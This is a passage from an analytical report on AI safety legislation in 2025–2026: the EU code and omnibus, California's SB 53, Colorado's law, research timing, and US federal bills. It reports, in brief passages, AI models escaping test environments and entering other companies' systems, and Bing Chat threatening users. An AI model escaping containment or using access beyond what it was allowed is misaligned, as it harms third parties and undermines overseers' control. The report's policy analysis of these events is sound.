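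The requirement for outside testing survived with two exemptions, which are summarised in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. They cover developers that cannot appoint a qualified evaluator and models that are "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. Suppose a developer has assessed a model that scores 60 on tests of general ability and biological knowledge. Under the second exemption, a cheaper version scoring 52 could skip outside testing if the developer foresaw no new way for it to cause harm, but a new flagship scoring 75 could not.

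That exemption makes technical sense, because retesting a weaker model usually reveals little, and it also saves companies money. But it has a gap, because a model that outsiders have never tested can serve as the safe comparison if it was on the market before the code came out and the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The experts restored outside testing, a safeguard that companies had opposed. They had less success with the list of risks, perhaps because the companies had a legal argument based on the Act's definition.

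### Who could speak to the chairs

Companies also had better access to the people writing the code. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the AI Office held workshops only for model developers, and 15 American companies made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations could attend only the larger meetings, where they submitted questions through an app and voted on which ones the chairs should answer. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the March draft, when organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

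In the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers*, the AI Office promised all participants minutes of the developers' meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said the minutes never arrived. Some of those sources were anonymous, so the lobby papers are firmer evidence than the complaints about procedure. The Commission did not answer the group's questions before publication.

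Google, by contrast, complained in January 2025 that other participants in the process "heavily outweighed" developers. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain suggested the arrangement could be a compromise, because the Act had not required the AI Office to include civil society. The chairs of the safety chapter later acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints, but called their chapter the best framework of its kind.

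Companies also had power because they could refuse to sign the code. One civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without their signatures. Meta did refuse in July 2025. A refusal is less serious than it sounds, because developers that don't sign must still obey the Act. But the possibility of refusal gave the chairs a reason to accommodate companies, which the drafters of a binding rule would not have had.

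### Official channels for later findings

The Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission can then investigate and place the model under the stricter rules, even if its training used less than the threshold of 10^25 operations. A laboratory that finds a dangerous ability in a smaller model could therefore take its results to a panel member. The Commission decides how to respond to an alert, which can bring a model under existing duties but cannot create new ones.

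Experts could do little about the threshold itself without a decision by the Commission. When the code came out, the chairs of the safety chapter urged the Commission to consider updating the threshold or adding measures of capability. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 within a few years. Nine months later, the Commission had still not committed to a change, Bertuzzi reported.

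California has a slower process, in which the Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations on the definitions in SB 53. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists the factors that the department must consider, including thresholds in federal law and international standards, the views of academics and others, and whether outsiders can verify which companies the law covers. The definitions should also reflect the scientific literature.

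The department accepted comments for its first report, due on 1 January 2027, only until the end of May 2026. The legislature would then have to pass a bill, and California bills usually take effect the following January (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). A researcher's finding submitted in May 2026 would therefore not normally change a definition until January 2028, about 19 months later. The advocacy group ARI criticised this weakness in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025).

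### SB 53 in its first year

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that the main value of SB 53 is the evidence it should produce for later laws. The law is meant to ease something like Collingridge's dilemma by letting companies design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and giving state bodies the power to check.

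How well this works depends on choices officials are still making, such as how detailed a company's safety framework must be and which incident reports to look at first. Researchers can influence these choices without a new bill. One of the report's writers has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

However, the law may miss some of the most useful evidence. In September 2025 legislators narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A loss of control now counts only if it kills or injures someone. Suppose a model breaks out of a test environment and enters another company's database, but nobody gets hurt. Its developer would probably have to report this only if the model had also deceived the developer in a way that showed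 a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Such events have already happened. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues mention models that gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on other platforms.

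Newsom responded on 18 September 2026 by ordering state agencies to develop new safety plans, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, the article reports. Four outside experts, including the AI governance scholars Gillian Hadfield and Rob Reich, advised on the resulting recommendations, which came out on 18 November. Under them, the state would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing throughout development. It could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI systems to design their own successors.

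The incidents clearly came first, and the governor's office cited them as a reason to act. They explain the timing better than the content, because SB 1047 already included outside audits and a shutdown requirement in 2024. Industry opposition may also have weakened. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI had asked in August for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards". The recommendations are not law. On 7 December Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a new AI safety bill, AB 1, described in her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026).

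### The EU's AI omnibus

While California was considering a stricter law, the EU was postponing part of its AI Act. The Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or scoring credit, were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 7 May, negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed on an amending law, the AI omnibus, that would delay them. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Matheson's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act* (2026).

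| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The main argument for delay was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards explaining how companies could comply. Many were not due until late 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026). This was evidence about whether companies could follow the rules, not whether the systems were safe. The Commission had used a similar argument when it called a broader deforestation law premature.

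The late standards justify some delay for hiring software, since companies would otherwise have had to comply before the standards existed. They are a weaker reason for the second delay, because makers of medical devices would already have had about seven months between the expected standards and their original deadline. The omnibus gave them another year. Morgan Lewis also mentions sustained industry pressure, which could explain the extra time.

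The case against delay is that people whom these systems reject for a job or a loan must wait longer for protection. This harm was hard to measure because no company had yet had to comply and there were no enforcement records. Parliament resisted some of the Commission's other changes. It restored a duty to register certain systems that their providers do not consider high-risk, and it kept a strict test for using sensitive personal data to detect bias.

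The omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Companies had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The ban was most likely a response to a scandal in January 2026, when users of xAI's chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised images of real women and children.

The wording fits that explanation. A ban aimed at "nudifier" apps could have covered only systems intended to make such images. The adopted text also covers systems whose providers have not put adequate technical safeguards in place, which could include a general chatbot like Grok. The images users made with Grok caused a scandal, but they were also evidence of a missing safeguard. It is unclear whether a private report of the same weakness from a laboratory would have led legislators to add a ban to a law meant to reduce companies' obligations.

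### Colorado's law, replaced before it took effect

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take care to prevent discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. Legislators did not agree on revisions in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session they only postponed the law to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026).

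A working group that included legislators and the governor's office then tried to break the deadlock. Meanwhile, xAI sued to stop the law, the US Justice Department joined the case, and a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to ComplianceHub's *Colorado SB189 passed AI Act repealed* (2026). Within about two weeks the legislature passed a replacement, SB 26-189, by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

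Colorado's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions. It drops the duty to prevent discrimination and the requirements for impact assessments and risk-management programmes, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The privacy group EPIC objected in *Colorado Legislature again amends landmark AI law* (2026) that the law removed many important safety and testing requirements.

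Political pressure explains these cuts better than new technical evidence does. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado scales back AI law with targeted implications for health care* (2026) attributes the change to scrutiny from the federal government and the governor. Industry had also criticised the law heavily. Because the 2024 law never took effect, nobody could measure whether its impact assessments reduced discrimination or what they cost, so supporters had no results to defend it with.

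Colorado still has to write detailed rules for its new AI law. The 2024 law made writing such rules optional, but the new one requires it, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Researchers could help define when a tool "materially influences" a decision, for example by measuring how often people overrule its recommendations.

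## Fitting research to legislative calendars

Colorado replaced its AI law before anyone could measure its effects. Researchers face a similar problem with pending bills, because a new study usually takes longer than the legislature spends considering a bill.

### How long bills and studies take

California's legislature publishes its deadlines in advance. In 2026, the last day to pass a bill was a little over six months after the last day to introduce one. The table shows when a team would have had to begin a nine-month study to finish by each deadline.

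| Step | Deadline in 2026 | Latest start for a nine-month study |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 20 February | 20 May 2025 |
| First chamber's policy committee (bills that cost money) | 24 April | 24 July 2025 |
| Passage by the first chamber | 29 May | 29 August 2025 |
| Second chamber's policy committee | 2 July | 2 October 2025 |
| Final passage | 31 August | 30 November 2025 |
| Governor's signature or veto | 30 September | 30 December 2025 |

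In odd-numbered years the last two deadlines fall about two weeks later.

Research times vary more, so these estimates are rough. A laboratory that already has a test can run it on a new model in days or a few weeks. Designing a new experiment, especially one with human volunteers, often takes six months to a year. Writing up a preprint may take another month, and posting it takes a few days. Peer review is slower. NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, takes submissions in May, announces decisions in September and meets in December. The voting-machine study described earlier appeared at a conference ten months after its release as a technical report.

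Suppose a team starts a nine-month study on 20 February 2026, the day a legislator introduces a relevant bill. It has results on 20 November, seven weeks after the governor's deadline, and posts a preprint around Christmas. If it submits the paper to NeurIPS the following May, it presents the work in December 2027, by which time the law has probably been in force for almost a year.

The team would have a better chance in an odd-numbered year. California's sessions last two years, so a bill that stalls in its first chamber in 2027 can resume in January 2028, but the chamber must pass it by the end of that month. A study begun in February 2027 would be ready for the January hearings.

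The team could also report early, but the results would be less reliable. Suppose the study gives a model to half of 200 volunteers and compares how many in each group complete a laboratory task. If about half of all volunteers succeed, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is roughly 14 percentage points. By April the team has tested only 20 volunteers per group, which raises the margin to 31 points. If the true effect is 20 points, the full study would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting it, and the April version about 24 percent. An April result would also have to exceed 31 points to stand out from chance, so any positive finding reported to the committee would overstate the true effect by at least half.

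### Three ways to be on time

A team can do general research before any bill exists, an approach in line with Kingdon's theory. For example, research linking training computation to performance already existed when EU negotiators wanted a threshold for the AI Act. Starting early also gives other laboratories time to repeat the work. But AI results go out of date quickly. A committee in 2027 may not care what a model from 2025 could do, so the team has to keep rerunning its tests on newer models. It also risks choosing a subject that no legislator ever takes up.

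Another approach is to answer drafters' questions as they arise. In November 2026 three members of Congress published an outline of a federal AI safety bill while "continuing to seek input" from experts, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A discussion draft followed about two weeks later. In two weeks a laboratory can do little more than rerun an old test or explain what it measured. Quick answers also take staff time. The congressional pilot described earlier used about 29 hours of researchers' time per office. The larger problem is that a hurried answer may be wrong and nobody may check it before it becomes law. A laboratory can reduce that risk by telling the drafter how sure it is and publishing the answer afterwards, which would also help others trace the source of the resulting clause.

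The riskiest strategy is to hold results until attention peaks. It can work because politicians are looking for solutions then, but people who notice the timing may wonder what else the team is holding back. In the earlier Bayesian example, the independent laboratory reported danger 60 percent of the time when a risk was real and 10 percent when it wasn't, a likelihood ratio of 6. Suppose legislators suspect that the laboratory runs three tests and releases only an alarming result. They would then expect it to report danger 94 percent of the time if the risk were real and 27 percent if it were not, a ratio of about 3.5. Even if the suspicion were false, a legislator who starts at 20 percent would reach 46 percent instead of 60, and would no longer support the rule.

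Waiting for a scandal also leaves the flaw unfixed, which is hard for a safety team to justify. The engineers who opposed the US piracy bills did better by publishing months before the protests grew.

The best plan for the team in the example is probably to give the committee its older results in April, answer the sponsor's questions over the summer, and publish the new study when it is ready. By then groups will be choosing their bills for the next session. California's working group, by contrast, released a draft and a final report while the legislature was still considering SB 53, which a team can do only if it starts early.

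### How much evidence lawmakers should wait for

All of this assumes that lawmakers should have good evidence before they act. How good is a matter of dispute.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that demanding too much evidence before regulating AI can prevent anyone from getting that evidence. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat threatened users in early 2023, so outsiders learned little. Some social harms are hard to measure in a laboratory. A clean record can also mislead: the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986. Technology companies also employ or fund many of the people who produce the evidence.

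Casper and his co-authors separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a reason to delay a ban, but think it is a reason to require disclosure sooner. They list 15 process rules, including model registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count, the EU had nine of these fully in place in February 2025, and the United States had one.

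An invented example shows why the two kinds of rule might need different amounts of evidence. Suppose a harm would cost society 100 units, and either a reporting duty costing 1 unit or a ban costing 20 would halve it. If *p* is the probability that the risk is real, a rule is worth having when

*p* × 50 > cost,

which means above 2 percent for the reporting duty and above 40 percent for the ban. A legislator who puts the risk at 10 percent should want the first and not the second. Reports prevent harm only if somebody acts on them, though. If the duty prevented only a tenth of the harm, the bar for it would rise to 10 percent.

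Several critics of early regulation quoted by Casper and colleagues would reject parts of this reasoning. Martin Casado, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, thinks lawmakers should leave the existing rules alone until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. If criminals can do the same damage with ordinary software, a special rule for AI models adds cost but little safety. On this view, the 100 units in the example are the wrong number, because most of the harm would happen anyway.

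Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to *p* itself because they consider estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most tasks, "not meaningful" without past data to calibrate them. They conclude that policymakers should not commit themselves based on such guesses. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed SB 1047 in 2024 on more practical grounds. They saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and worried that a law aimed at hypothetical risks could harm American competitiveness.

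Bommasani and 16 co-authors offered a milder version in 2024, asking for a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy", which leaves room for light reporting duties. They disagree with Casper and his co-authors less than the rhetoric suggests. Casper's group considered their proposed milestones too vague to guide anyone, and complained that five of the 17 had not disclosed ties to companies. The five should have disclosed those ties, but the ties don't refute the argument.

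I think the case for process rules is stronger, provided they really do cost little and somebody reads the reports. Events have also strengthened it. In 2026 models broke out of test environments and entered other companies' systems, so loss of control is no longer hypothetical. No comparable event has settled Casado's question about marginal risk, which needs experiments comparing people who have a model with people who have only ordinary tools.

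### Whether NeurIPS could speak for the field

Lawmakers who hear from experts who disagree may want to know what most researchers think. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that no body exists to tell them. Universities and companies generate evidence, and the International Scientific Report on AI, which 96 experts wrote under Yoshua Bengio, summarises it. But the report mainly collects findings, including points on which researchers already agree, rather than helping them reach agreement.

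He proposes NeurIPS because policymakers respect it and it can bring the field together; over 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments and organisations nominate its experts, who discuss the evidence in working groups until they reach reasoned agreement rather than voting. Where they can't agree, the reports use fixed terms for degrees of likelihood and record the dissent.

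Industry influence is a problem. Casper and colleagues note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the top 20 organisations by papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2023. Bommasani acknowledges the problem but thinks conflict-of-interest rules like those for peer review can contain it. That may be optimistic, since a statement on regulation affects a company's profits more directly than a paper's acceptance does.

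Speed is another difficulty, because a bill may be open for only six months and the IPCC has produced six full reports in 37 years. NeurIPS meets every December, just before California's legislators introduce their bills, so a short statement from the conference on one narrow question, such as how well computation predicts dangerous abilities, could arrive in time. The United Nations has since created a scientific panel on AI, modeled partly on the IPCC, and it might take over this role.

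### The federal bills of 2026

Congress gives researchers much less notice than California does. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. They asked experts and the public for comments before introducing it, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act. Researchers therefore had seven weeks to influence the text, with no published closing date.

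The text changed a good deal in those weeks. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), by Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy, compares the versions:

- Developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days.
- Basic duties would apply to anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever their revenue.
- The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.
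- Federal law would preempt, or override, state rules on three subjects (transparency, outside audits and incident reports) instead of all state rules on developing AI.
- The June draft's protections for whistleblowers disappeared.

Scott Peters, one of the bill's sponsors, credited the improvement to "input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates," according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). His statement indicates that researchers' input reached the drafters, but it doesn't identify a specific finding. Advocacy groups had spent June attacking preemption. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that a Massachusetts coalition wrote to Trahan about it and that ARI had run advertisements in her state. This political pressure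 is enough to explain why the preemption was narrowed.

Dates also suggest that Parshall did not prompt a change he had called for. He had complained that the June draft's revenue thresholds would miss a rich laboratory with nothing to sell, and the July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), fixed this. But he published the complaint only two days before his article on the new bill, and the bill's printed text is time-stamped 22 July. The drafters had almost certainly made the change already, perhaps because somebody else had raised the problem earlier.

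The week the bill was introduced, news also broke that an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and reached systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Representative Erin Houchin cited the escape when the bill came out. The escape probably didn't lead to the 72-hour deadline, since New York's law already had the same one. But it did lead to a request for new text. According to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought in August to add language on containing models and wanted a committee to start amending the bill in September.

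That timetable was ambitious. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. Meanwhile, in a letter, ARI and other groups urged the Senate to respond to the summer's incidents with binding standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further (ARI, 2026).

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would let the Commerce Department block a model only after persuading a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. July's FRONTIER Act would instead let the Secretary act first on a written finding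 and defend it at a hearing afterwards.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports an objection from Nathan Calvin of Encode that Anthropic's draft bill tells the court to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. Hashim thought the draft much weaker than FRONTIER overall, but saw improvements in company security and the handling of containment failures. A court hearing does protect a developer from an arbitrary official, and Hashim thought Anthropic was reacting to its treatment by a "capricious" administration. Anthropic said the draft's preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

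By 4 December, Congress had three main proposals, none of them law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, whose sponsors had published an outline in November.

| Version | Power to stop a model | Who checks models | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July | Commerce, after a written finding | Auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Overridden on three subjects |
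| Anthropic's draft, October | A federal court, at Commerce's request | Registered evaluators without a licence | Overridden on similar subjects |
| FRONTIER, revised | Government can block dangerous models | Independent verifiers | Stronger laws stand |
| MONITOR | Approval needed before release | Independent verifiers | Stronger laws stand |
| SAFE | Commerce can block release | Government evaluators inside companies | Stronger laws stand |

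None of the three bills still included preemption, which the June draft had treated as a concession needed for a deal with Republicans. The groups that wrote to the Senate had asked for its removal, and the Democrats had since won the midterm elections, so a new test result probably doesn't explain the change. Removing preemption may have lost the bills some support. Obernolte was still talking to Trahan but had not formally joined her revised bill, and only SAFE had a Republican backer.

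### Whether the Mythos findings changed any text

On 28 July Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that roughly halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. The result came too late for the FRONTIER Act's July text but months before the December proposals.

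I have found no federal lawmaker who cited Mythos to support a clause, and no clause that changed because of it. The press releases for FRONTIER in July and SAFE in November mention models escaping and hacking other companies, but no test of what a model could do. Jacobs, for example, said that companies' "own models break out of test environments". Staff may still have used the Mythos results privately.

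The executive branch reacted more visibly to AI's cyber abilities. President Trump signed an order in early June that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, and in December the National Security Agency urged "immediate" action on cryptography standards after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hashim and colleagues. Agencies can act on a finding about a specific weakness without winning a vote. Legislators seem to respond more readily to incidents that have victims, perhaps because such incidents can be explained in a sentence.

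### What is still open in Congress

Sponsors of any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will have to reintroduce it, and can rewrite any part of it. The largest open choices are who tests the models, whether the government sets binding safety standards, and whether developers are liable for what their models do to others. SAFE would also let a federal body require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Enforcing that limit would require a measure of growth that companies can't easily game, which is a research problem. Most of SAFE's provisions would take effect only after 18 months, which is long enough for one laboratory to finish a nine-month study and another to repeat it.

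Smaller questions may be easier for a research team to influence. Parshall wanted the July bill to define "loss of control", specify what an incident report must contain, and let officials lower the computing threshold instead of raising it. A laboratory that has studied escapes from test environments could draft the definition and the reporting requirements before the new Congress meets.
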